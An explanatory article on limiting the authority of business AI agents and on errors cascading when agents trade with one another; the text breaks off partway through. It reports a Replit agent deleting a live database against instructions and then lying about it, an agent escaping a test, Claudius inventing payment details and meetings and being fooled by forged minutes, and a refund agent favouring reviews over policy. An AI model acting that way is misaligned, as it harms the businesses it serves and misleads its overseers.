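# Limits on the autonomy of business AI agents, and cascading failures when agents transact with one another

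## What a business agent is and how it comes to buy and sell

A business AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a company by letting a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, choose the steps. Companies use agents to order goods, answer customers, approve refunds and pay invoices. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them. This is harder to decide when the other party to a deal also uses an agent. One agent can then treat the other's error as fact and pass it on to firms that had no part in making it, a chain of errors known as a cascading failure.

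An imaginary bicycle maker has two agents. Its stock agent reads sales figures and forecasts how many bicycles the shops will want, and its purchasing agent orders tyres to match. The tyre suppliers run sales agents that quote prices and accept orders. A principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts, so the bicycle maker is the principal of its two agents, and each supplier is the principal of its own sales agent. A handoff occurs when the stock agent passes its forecast to the purchasing agent, which uses it as input. A supplier's quote is also a handoff, but between companies.

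### Planning, acting, observing

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, counts a system as an agent only if it runs a particular loop. In this loop, a model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. Tools are connections to other software, such as a stock database, an email account or an order form. "Plans" describes the kind of output the model produces and does not imply human-like understanding.

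Suppose the purchasing agent has to get 1,200 tyres to the factory by 1 March. The model first plans to ask the usual supplier, which replies that it has 700 in stock. The model then changes the plan, perhaps to take the 700 and ask two other suppliers for the rest, and the loop repeats until the tyres are on order or the agent reaches a limit. The software surrounding the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actual emails and orders and feeds the results back. A company can also set the harness to hold an action until a person agrees to it.

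A fixed workflow has no such loop. The simplest kind is a reorder rule, which many firms have used for decades, such as ordering 600 tyres from supplier A when stock falls below 300. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the large model developer Anthropic, defines a workflow as a system in which models and tools follow code paths set by a programmer, and an agent as a system in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A language model that reads a supplier's email, picks out the price and passes it to a fixed ordering step is therefore still part of a workflow. If supplier A has gone out of business, the workflow stops or fails, whereas an agent would look for another supplier.

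That flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where developers can't predict the number of steps. It warns that agents cost more to run and that their errors can compound. A workflow is probably the better choice for much routine purchasing.

### What an agent can do, what it may do, and when it must ask

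Discussions of agents often use "autonomy" for three different things. The first is ability, which is what the model and its tools can technically do. The second is authority, which is what the agent is allowed to commit its company to. The third is autonomy proper, which is how far the agent can decide and act without a person approving each step.

The bicycle maker's purchasing agent might be able to fill in the order form of any web shop. Its authority might cover only tyres and inner tubes from four approved suppliers, up to €25,000 per order, until the end of the season. It might also have to ask the purchasing manager before placing any order above €10,000. The company can change the agent's ability, its authority or its approval threshold without changing the other two. A better model immediately increases the agent's ability, but is not in itself a reason to raise the €25,000 limit.

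The confusion also appears in research. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. They therefore measure how well an agent performs and treat the result as a sign of how independently it acts. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil object to this by comparing agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. Their procedure first rates an agent's ability, which sets the highest level of independence it can be given. Reviewers then choose the level the company will allow, based on the possible damage, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and who will answer for them. If the risk is too high, they move down a level, and if it is too high even with a person in full control, the company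 should redesign the system before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay in the lower three of their five levels, where people either act themselves or supervise an agent whose actions need approval, can be reversed, or have their harm limited in some other way.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a separate scale for how often a person must consent, with five levels named after the person's role. Grading automation this way is an old idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

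| Role of the person | How the work divides | What it could mean for a tyre order |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person directs every action | A buyer tells the agent which prices to fetch, and when to order |
| Collaborator | Person and agent plan and act together | Buyer and agent work on one draft order, and the buyer can take over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise or preferences | The agent asks which tread the spring models need, then arranges the rest |
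| Approver | The agent asks only when it fails or meets a risk that calls for approval | The agent asks before a large order or a first order from a new supplier |
| Observer | The person can watch and use an emergency stop | The buyer reads the log on Friday |

None of these levels determines how much the agent may spend or on what. An observer-level agent restricted to €50 orders of inner tubes may well be a smaller risk than an approver-level agent with unrestricted access to the company's accounts. The consultancy Thoughtworks distinguishes an instruction to act from permission to spend, and lists what a usable grant of authority must contain: a legal principal, a business purpose, an owner, a budget, a class of permitted counterparties and a time limit. Payment companies are building digitally signed mandates that record some of these terms in a form software can check. According to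 UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*, which relays a report in Fortune, Amazon's purchasing agents for business software already separate authority from consent. The buying company sets a budget and permitted product categories, then writes separate rules for which purchases need a person's approval.

### A purchase, stage by stage

A purchase begins with a need. The stock agent forecasts 600 bicycles for spring, which will require 1,200 tyres. Nothing has left the company yet, so correcting a wrong forecast takes only as long as noticing it. But the error is hard to notice, because a wrong number looks as plausible in the purchasing agent's input as the right one would.

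The purchasing agent then turns the need into requirements (size, tread, delivery date) and searches for suppliers who meet them. The Amazon agents do the equivalent for software, and they also read contract terms and suppliers' security audits. At this stage the company can still decide not to buy, without penalty.

At the quote stage the supplier states a price, a quantity and a date, and the two sides may bargain. Software already does this at scale for buyers. Reid and colleagues cite Walmart, where agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with suppliers within set parameters. Those suppliers are still people, whereas the bicycle maker's example has agents on both sides. A supplier's sales agent would need to check two things about the purchasing agent before relying on it. Earp-Thomas (2026), in *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, an article from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, distinguishes authentication,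 which shows that the agent is genuine and whom it acts for, from authorization, which shows that its principal has empowered it to make this particular purchase.

Commitment is the stage at which the company becomes bound. Under contract law, a deal generally binds once one side accepts the other's offer. If the supplier's quote was a firm offer, the purchasing agent's acceptance completes the contract. If the quote only invited orders, the contract forms when the supplier confirms the order. The exact moment depends on the terms and the governing law. Earp-Thomas asks whether an agent that clicks "I agree" on a site its user has never visited has bound the user, and leaves the question open. He advises merchants to make sure that a human is agreeing, or that the user has expressly authorized the agent to accept.

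In practice the supplier won't wait for the legal answer. It allocates stock, ships goods or places orders with its own subcontractors, and from then on the buyer cannot reverse the deal alone. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical server purchase in which a company authorizes its agent to spend $20,000, realizes during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in its access system. The agent checked the limit only once, at the start, and closes the deal above $10,000. The company is left with the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed. A cancellation period after the commitment would reduce the harm, but only if the rules already included one.

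An agent can also make commitments that don't look like spending. Thoughtworks mentions exclusivity, renewal obligations and access to data, and points out that ten purchases, each permitted on its own, can leave a company dependent on one supplier. A purchasing agent that keeps choosing the cheapest tyre could make the bicycle maker dependent in this way without ever exceeding €25,000.

Money usually becomes hard to recover once it is paid, and in trade between businesses payment tends to come well after commitment. "Net 30" terms, under which the buyer pays within thirty days of the invoice, still dominate, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026). During those weeks the bicycle maker still holds the money it owes, so a person has time to find a mistake and the company has something to bargain with. Once a bank transfer reaches the supplier, getting the money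 back generally takes the supplier's cooperation or a legal claim. Card dispute rules, however, treat an agent's purchase like any other online sale, according to *Seu próximo cliente não vai marcar reunião* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, so most of the risk falls on the seller if the customer contests the charge.

Agents may shorten the delay before payment. Exame describes purchasing agents rejecting a seller that insists on thirty-day billing in favor of a competitor that can take payment at once. PYMNTS expects that buyers' and suppliers' agents may eventually negotiate the payment date, trading a discount for money a few days sooner. Both practices would be efficient, but they would also remove a delay that currently works as an unintended safety margin.

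A mistake in an order first shows up in physical goods at delivery. If the tyres are the wrong size, a warehouse worker may see at a glance what neither agent could check. Unused tyres can go back if the supplier accepts returns. Tyres already fitted to wheels are harder to return, and data or services already delivered to another company can't really be returned at all.

The last stage, which most purchases never reach, is a dispute, and its outcome depends on records. A seller needs proof of what it offered, what the buyer accepted and what arrived. A buyer may call a purchase unauthorized when its agent misread a preference, while the bank and the merchant see a valid order. Earp-Thomas expects systems to have an advantage if they can show which instruction the agent followed and which conditions triggered the payment. When two agents trade, those records are split between two companies'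 logs, which aren't linked unless the companies arranged for it.

### Whose rules bind the agent at the other end

The bicycle maker's ability to prevent or undo a bad purchase depends on what governance it shares with the supplier. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The bicycle maker governs its stock agent and purchasing agent this way. It writes their instructions, grants their permissions, keeps their logs and can switch them off. Things still go wrong, but the company has access to every part of the system.

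In federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, which may come from a contract between them or from an intermediary such as a marketplace. A tyre marketplace could require one format for orders, define "place order", check identities, allow a day for cancellation and rule on disputes. The bicycle maker still controls only its own agents. It cannot inspect a supplier's agent or read its logs unless the rules provide for that, and the supplier's agent rightly works for the supplier.

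Open environments have no common authority. When the purchasing agent finds a cheap tyre shop on the web, nobody vouches for the shop, and the bicycle maker may not even know whether a person or a program is replying. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any counterparty in an open environment may be hostile. A company can confine its agent to a few actions that could do little harm, or rely on identity registries and reputation systems that participants adopt voluntarily, most of which are still immature.

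A company enters the federated or open setting, they write, by choosing to operate there, but their own caution about singular governance complicates this. A company may govern the whole of a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers, but once one of them starts using an agent, the system includes an agent the company doesn't control. The company may not have chosen this, except by opening an email address or a web form years earlier.

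Little would alert the bicycle maker that its supplier now uses an agent. Its own purchasing agent writes to the same address and gets replies in the same polite English. No contract has changed, and no new software has gone through review. The same can happen on the selling side when a cyclist lets an AI browser argue for a refund through the customer service page. Consumers can adopt such tools without a risk department's approval. Some systems do identify agents. In October 2025 the card network Visa and the internet company Cloudflare launched a protocol that lets shops recognise trusted shopping agents, and Mastercard's Agent Pay shows the merchant and the banks that an agent made the purchase. But these systems work at the shop's website or at payment, and a supplier that answers a price enquiry by email doesn't have to send any such signal.

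The change matters because purchasing habits rely on there being a person at the other end. If the stock agent's forecast has an extra zero and the purchasing agent asks for 12,000 tyres, a sales representative who has known the bicycle maker for years might well ring up and ask if that is right. A sales agent may only check that 12,000 tyres are available and confirm the order.

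## Why companies give agents little authority

A bicycle maker has to restrict its own agent if it can't count on a person at the supplier to question an order for 12,000 tyres. Most large companies seem to restrict their agents already. Agustin Huerta of the software firm Globant says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that few organizations give agents much freedom to act. Agents only fetch records, summarize them and draft documents.

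### What companies allow today

Surveys broadly support Huerta's impression. *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) reports the answers of 505 decision makers at Global 2000 companies, which are among the world's largest listed firms. HFS Research ran the survey with Infosys, an IT company that sells agent services. Infosys describes the sample as more than 500 enterprises, but the report's figure is a count of people, some of whom may work for the same company.

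The survey's most quoted finding is that 60% of respondents say their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks. The researchers use "rules-based" to cover two answers. 29% said their best agent executes one task, such as sending a reminder, and 31% said it handles multi-step logic, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval. Such an agent may interpret the invoice quite freely, but somebody else approves the payment. Only 7% had agents that coordinate with people or other agents on their own.

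Companies restrict agents' access to data even more tightly. Only 12% of respondents were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and 53% allowed it only under set rules for particular uses. Explaining why they don't delegate more of their own work, 40% said they worried that errors could affect customers, performance or compliance, while 14% said they didn't fully trust AI to make the right decisions. This may mean they care more about the consequences of an agent's errors than about how often it makes them.

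*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that agents were spreading quickly among large companies. Of respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. But "scaling" measures how widely a company uses agents, not what they may commit the company to. An agent that drafts purchase orders for every factory counts as scaled even if a buyer signs each order.

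In another survey by HFS Research (2026), 545 senior executives expected on average to scale agents across the business within about 17 months. However, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) describes companies restricting what agents can do and which systems they can reach, after an OpenAI agent escaped a test in July and hacked another AI company. None of these figures gives the largest sum an agent may commit without approval, which would be the most direct measure of its authority.

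### How errors add up over a long task

Anthropic warns that agents' errors can compound. If a task requires all *n* of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Suppose checks catch and correct nine errors in ten. The chance that a step goes wrong and stays wrong falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. Of the two results, this one is more useful to a company, because the company can add checks without waiting for a better model.

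The formula assumes that each step fails independently and that any uncorrected error ruins the task. The 90% figure also assumes that corrections are sound. Real purchases often break these assumptions, and 37% is too pessimistic when errors are caught and corrected or are harmless. If the agent mistypes a postcode, for example, the supplier's order form may reject it, and the agent sees the rejection and tries again. An awkward sentence in a price enquiry does no harm.

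Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent gets every step right in 99 of 100 equally long tasks, but misunderstands the other task from the start and gets every step wrong. It is right on 99% of steps and completes 99% of tasks. If its errors were instead independent from step to step, the same accuracy would let it complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks. A company therefore can't infer an agent's success rate from its accuracy per step and has to measure whole tasks.

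The formula is too optimistic when a check tends to miss the same errors as the agent. If the agent has recorded the tyre size as 26 inches instead of 28, a check by the same model using the same notes may well approve the order.

### What tests of whole tasks have found

The best-known measurements of whole tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

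The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has persisted in newer models. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted the curves to METR's run-by-run data. Ten models had 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes on the Time Horizon 1.1 task suite, which METR (2026) released in January. Zhao's fits imply that for nine of them, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A company would usually want an agent that pays invoices to succeed far more than 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, explaining that measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, estimated it from theory, proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would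 take a person. This is the formula above with minutes in place of steps, and it puts the 99% horizon at about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord has since changed his mind, and Zhao quotes him concluding in 2026 that failure rates decline as a task goes on. For a given 50% horizon, a declining rate means more of the failures come early, so the tasks an agent can do very reliably are shorter than under a constant rate. The size of the effect depends on a shape parameter *k*, which is 1 for a constant rate and below 1 for a falling one. The horizon at success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by (ln *p* / ln 0.5)^(1/*k*). Zhao cites estimates of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table applies the formula to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

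| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Longest task, falling failure rate (*k* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 1 minute 44 seconds | 25 seconds |

The bottom row is an extrapolation that no test has confirmed. Zhao also argues that whether the failure rate falls during a task cannot be determined from METR's curves. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and agents tend to fail early on the harder ones. The runs that continue are mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate appears to fall even if the rate within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two effects. In these runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate, and some evidence against it for five leading models, under assumptions that cannot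 be verified from the data.

On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern looks more like the clustered errors described above than like independent ones. A company can therefore learn a good deal by testing an agent several times on each kind of task it wants to delegate.

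METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its results do not give a success rate for purchase orders. The tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria that software can score, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier work. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. In May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

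The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in them would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the rate of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, which is another reason not to take the short times in the table literally.

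### Errors nobody notices, and goals that leave things out

Correcting nine errors in ten requires noticing them. Bain, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, says an agent that only appears to work is more dangerous than one that crashes. Such an agent may report that it completed an action it never took, or produce plausible output that nobody asked for. Bain recommends checking the systems the agent was supposed to change instead of relying on the agent's report.

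A company can also measure the wrong thing. The product and technology chief of Basware, an invoice-processing software company, warns in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that an agent can process invoices faster while causing more corrections and supplier disputes later. If the bicycle maker's agent rounds every order up to a full carton, no single order looks wrong, and the company finds the surplus tyres only at the annual stock count.

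Sometimes an agent makes no error in the usual sense and meets its target, but creates costs elsewhere in the business. In *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*, Ashish Chandra, who runs the AI company GFF AI, imagines an agent with the goal of keeping a factory supplied at the lowest possible cost. The agent finds a cheaper vendor, adjusts the order and speeds up the payment. Each step serves the goal, but the new vendor may need an extra quality check, the quantity may not fit in the warehouse, and the payment may skip an approval.

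An experienced buyer would know most of this without being told. The bicycle maker's buyer may remember that one supplier's tyres cracked two winters ago, or that another's August deliveries are always late, and may never have written either fact down. METR's tests reveal little about this kind of knowledge because the tasks are deliberately self-contained. METR compares the human performance it measures to that of a new hire or freelancer with little context. A company can add quality and delivery dates to the goal, but only if somebody thinks of them.

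### Why an instruction is not a limit

Telling the purchasing agent never to spend more than €25,000 makes a larger order less likely but not impossible. The instruction is part of the text from which the model produces its next step, and the harness carries out whatever action the agent's login permits. The Basware executive says that "instructions are not a control". On this view, the real limits are the permissions in the finance system. For example, an invoice agent may need permission to read a supplier's record, but it shouldn't therefore be allowed to change the supplier's bank details.

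In a widely reported 2025 case that Bain cites, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to make any. It then falsely told the developer that the deletion was irreversible. If its login had lacked permission to delete the database, the developer wouldn't have had to rely on the agent to follow instructions.

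Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University whom Das and Aryan quote, calls letting software carry out plans written by language models a "really bad idea" because the output is unpredictable. His argument doesn't require malice or a hidden plan. Amit Verma of Neuron7.ai, an AI company, says in the same article that some actions can run directly, some should need confirmation, and some should never be available to the model.

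Permissions also tend to grow. Jordan Mauriello, technology chief of the IT supplier SHI, told IT Brew that people grant access to solve a specific problem and forget to revoke it. The bicycle maker might give its agent access to a second bank account during a busy week in April and find in November that the agent still has it. Chandra adds that a limit on each action isn't enough if the agent can take many actions, so a company should also limit the total.

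### Who has to answer for the agent

A supplier that has shipped 12,000 tyres will invoice the bicycle maker, not the developer of the language model. However the law divides the loss, customers, regulators and the company's own board will want a person who can explain what happened. Bain says no amount of engineering removes this responsibility. Uri Haramati, chief executive of the software company Torii, similarly told IT Brew that every agent has a human owner.

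It is often unclear who in a company is responsible for its AI agents. Daher and colleagues report that 28% of respondents described responsibility for agents as fragmented or competing between departments, and another 20% said their company was still debating it. The survey asked about the agent programme as a whole, so an individual agent may have a clearer owner. Still, if nobody has settled who will answer for an agent's decisions, a manager has good reason to give the agent little authority.

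### Granting authority in stages

Many practitioners recommend starting an agent with almost no authority and adding more as it proves reliable. Basware names three stages. An Advisor recommends and a named employee decides. A Collaborator acts within agreed thresholds while a person reviews the exceptions. An Operator works alone within limits the company has already tested. The stages apply to each process separately, so the same agent could be an Operator when matching invoices to deliveries and an Advisor when choosing suppliers.

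At the bicycle maker, the agent might draft orders for the first few months while the buyer places them and notes each correction. The company could then let it order from the four approved suppliers on its own, up to €2,000 at first and later up to €10,000. Bain would start earlier, with synthetic data, and then run the agent alongside the people doing the work. It advises choosing a process with a clear owner, reversible actions and no risk of severe failure.

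An agent should also lose authority if its accuracy declines, so an Operator should go back to being a Collaborator or an Advisor. The Basware executive complains that almost every deployment plan describes how an agent gains authority, but very few describe how it loses it. The executive also claims that specialist AI, which Basware sells, can credibly start with more authority. A buyer should probably ask for evidence from its own invoices before accepting this claim.

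Bain, Basware and Chandra all want demonstrated performance, but none gives a number for how much is enough. An agent that gets 1% of orders wrong would complete 300 in a row without a mistake about 5% of the time. A company therefore needs roughly 300 orders in a row without a mistake before it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. A supermarket chain might place that many in a day, but the bicycle maker, with 40 tyre orders a year, would need more than seven years.

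An agent's track record may also become outdated before it is long enough to justify more authority. Bain warns that a supplier can change the underlying model or a connected tool without notice, and Chandra recommends reassessing an agent's authority whenever the task, data or operating environment changes. Expanding authority in stages works best when transactions are frequent, similar and cheap. For rare, large purchases, a small company will have to rely more on spending limits than on the agent's track record.

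### Would better models make limits unnecessary?

Much of the case for giving agents little authority is that they make errors, and models are making fewer of them. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time even without checks. Using his original model, which has a constant failure rate, Ord estimated that agents would do tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about four years after they could do them half the time. He assumed that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months. At the four-month doubling reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the same calculation gives about two years.

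Progress in tests may not carry over fully to business. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports continued rapid gains on some tasks but weaker results where the work requires judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the length of real research tasks completed at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The work at which models improve fastest is similar to comparing tyre prices, but probably not to judging whether a new supplier will still exist next year.

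Companies are also likely to give better agents longer tasks, and small error rates still add up over many steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. Unnoticed errors should become rarer, but those that remain may be harder to spot. A better model might check whether a cheaper tyre has passed a quality test, but it can't account for tyres that cracked two winters ago if nobody recorded the failures.

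The arguments about permissions and responsibility hardly depend on the model's quality. A more capable agent can do more with excess access, and the company still has to answer for the result. A company that places thousands of orders has reason to want both a better model, which makes bad orders less likely, and a spending limit, which caps what each one can cost.

Giving agents little authority also has drawbacks. Daher and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy cannot mature if its company never fully grants it authority, and that today's cautious limits can become permanent. The point is reasonable, although Infosys, their partner, profits when companies deploy more agents. A buyer who must approve every €50 order of inner tubes gains little from having an agent. Chandra, who also sells AI, concedes that elaborate controls could cancel out the benefits of automation. He proposes letting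 agents handle routine work freely within limits while people deal with the important exceptions. For the bicycle maker, that could mean letting the agent order inner tubes without approval from next spring, while a person still approves the first order from any new tyre supplier.

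## What happened when agents ran shops and traded

Since 2025, several trials have put agents in charge of small shops or let them bargain with one another. The sums were small, but the records are detailed enough to show whether an agent misjudged a price, believed a false claim or gave in to pressure. They could help the bicycle maker decide whether to let an agent order inner tubes alone.

### One agent and a fridge

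In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices and answered its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, restocked the fridge. It also played the wholesaler, but the agent's instructions did not include this fact.

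Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at judging prices. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a craze for metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from a large batch priced below what it had paid. It also missed easy profits, as when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

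Customers soon found they could talk Claudius into discounts. It handed out discount codes, let people use them to argue down prices it had already quoted, and gave some goods away. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius said it would abolish the codes, then brought them back within days. A price list can supply prices an agent lacks, but it won't help much if the agent then agrees to whatever discount a customer asks for.

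Customers paid through the app Venmo, and for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up, though nobody had tricked it into doing so. After a confused episode in which it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, it also recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

The trial covered one shop and one model, which is now old, and had no human shopkeeper for comparison. Its customers were unusually keen to make the agent misbehave. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on poor tools and instructions, and expected better ones to help.

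### What newer models and stricter procedures repaired

Anthropic tested that expectation in a second phase, described in another report titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no means of paying suppliers, so it had to go to a person before every purchase. The business opened machines in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

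Anthropic says compulsory procedures were among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the cost and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. The bicycle maker could adopt the same rule with any model. It is unclear how much the newer models contributed, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same period, and the employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

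Claudius also got a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Cash had to approve every financial decision, and no price could leave a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole value of the sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, and Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

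One of Cash's messages also contained an arithmetic error. It gave revenue so far as $2,649.20, the target as $15,000 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the gap should have been $12,350.80. An error of about $64 hardly matters in a vending machine business, but Claudius had no more reason to doubt that figure than the bicycle maker's purchasing agent has to doubt a forecast.

Neither agent was good at checking whether a deal was allowed. An engineer proposed setting a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If onions cost more by January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

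Claudius also accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed that a whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, and the people running the trial had to put Cash back in charge. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. The offer was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone.

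Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to trick Claudius. One showed it forged board minutes purportedly suspending Cash's power to approve decisions. Requiring a second agent's approval gives little protection if a customer can persuade the first agent that it no longer needs that approval.

By the end of the second phase, Claudius was much better at setting prices and somewhat better at refusing discounts, but people could still deceive it with an invented vote. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation, so the trial cannot show how well such defences would work.

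### Accounts from businesses

Accounts of faults in ordinary businesses give much less detail. CNBC published two in March 2026, and the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV relays both. John Bruggeman, the information security chief of the IT company CBTS, described a drinks maker whose AI system failed to recognize new holiday labels. The system treated them as a sign of an error and kept starting production runs, which produced hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. In the other case, which the broadcaster attributes to IBM, a customer service agent began to approve refunds that broke company policy. Such refunds had brought it positive reviews, and it started to put good reviews ahead of the policy.

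Both accounts are second-hand. Neither names the business that suffered the loss or gives a sum of money, and there is no published log to check them against. The drinks maker's system may not have been an agent, since image-recognition software connected to a fixed production rule could have failed in the same way. If each new batch carried the same holiday labels, it would have produced more of the apparent errors that triggered the next run.

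The refund case is easier to believe because Seymour Cash erred in the same direction. Refunds please customers immediately, but the cost appears later, in someone else's accounts. A company that wants its agent to follow a refund policy would do better to check a sample of refunds against the policy than to rely on customer ratings.

SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* reports that Starbucks withdrew a stock-counting tool from all its locations after a nine-month rollout. Workers had complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk and sometimes failed to recognize products. According to The Next Web, the tool was gone by 18 May 2026. Reuters had reported miscounts in February, when Starbucks said the tool had improved product availability. About eight weeks later, Starbucks told the supplier, NomadGo, to stop. Neither SAN nor The Next Web describes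 the tool as placing orders.

An AI system can also cost a company money without any power to spend it. Air Canada's chatbot, which couldn't issue refunds, told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after flying, although the airline's policy required approval before travel. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Limiting only what an agent can pay out would not prevent it from making this kind of commitment.

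### A market of agents

In December 2025, Anthropic followed the office shop, where an agent sold to people, with a trial in which agents both bought and sold. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 employees traded personal belongings through agents. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, what prices to accept and how to bargain. Each agent had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers on Slack, bargained in ordinary English and closed deals without consulting the people they represented. Afterwards, the employees met and exchanged the goods.

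The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from a pool of more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that neither side had an unfair advantage, and the ratings stayed close to 4. When Anthropic asked whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes.

Anthropic also tested whether a better model would get a better price. It ran four copies of the market at once with the same people and goods, and told nobody until the end which one was real. In the real market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Comparing the same person or item across markets removes much of the effect of some people owning better things.

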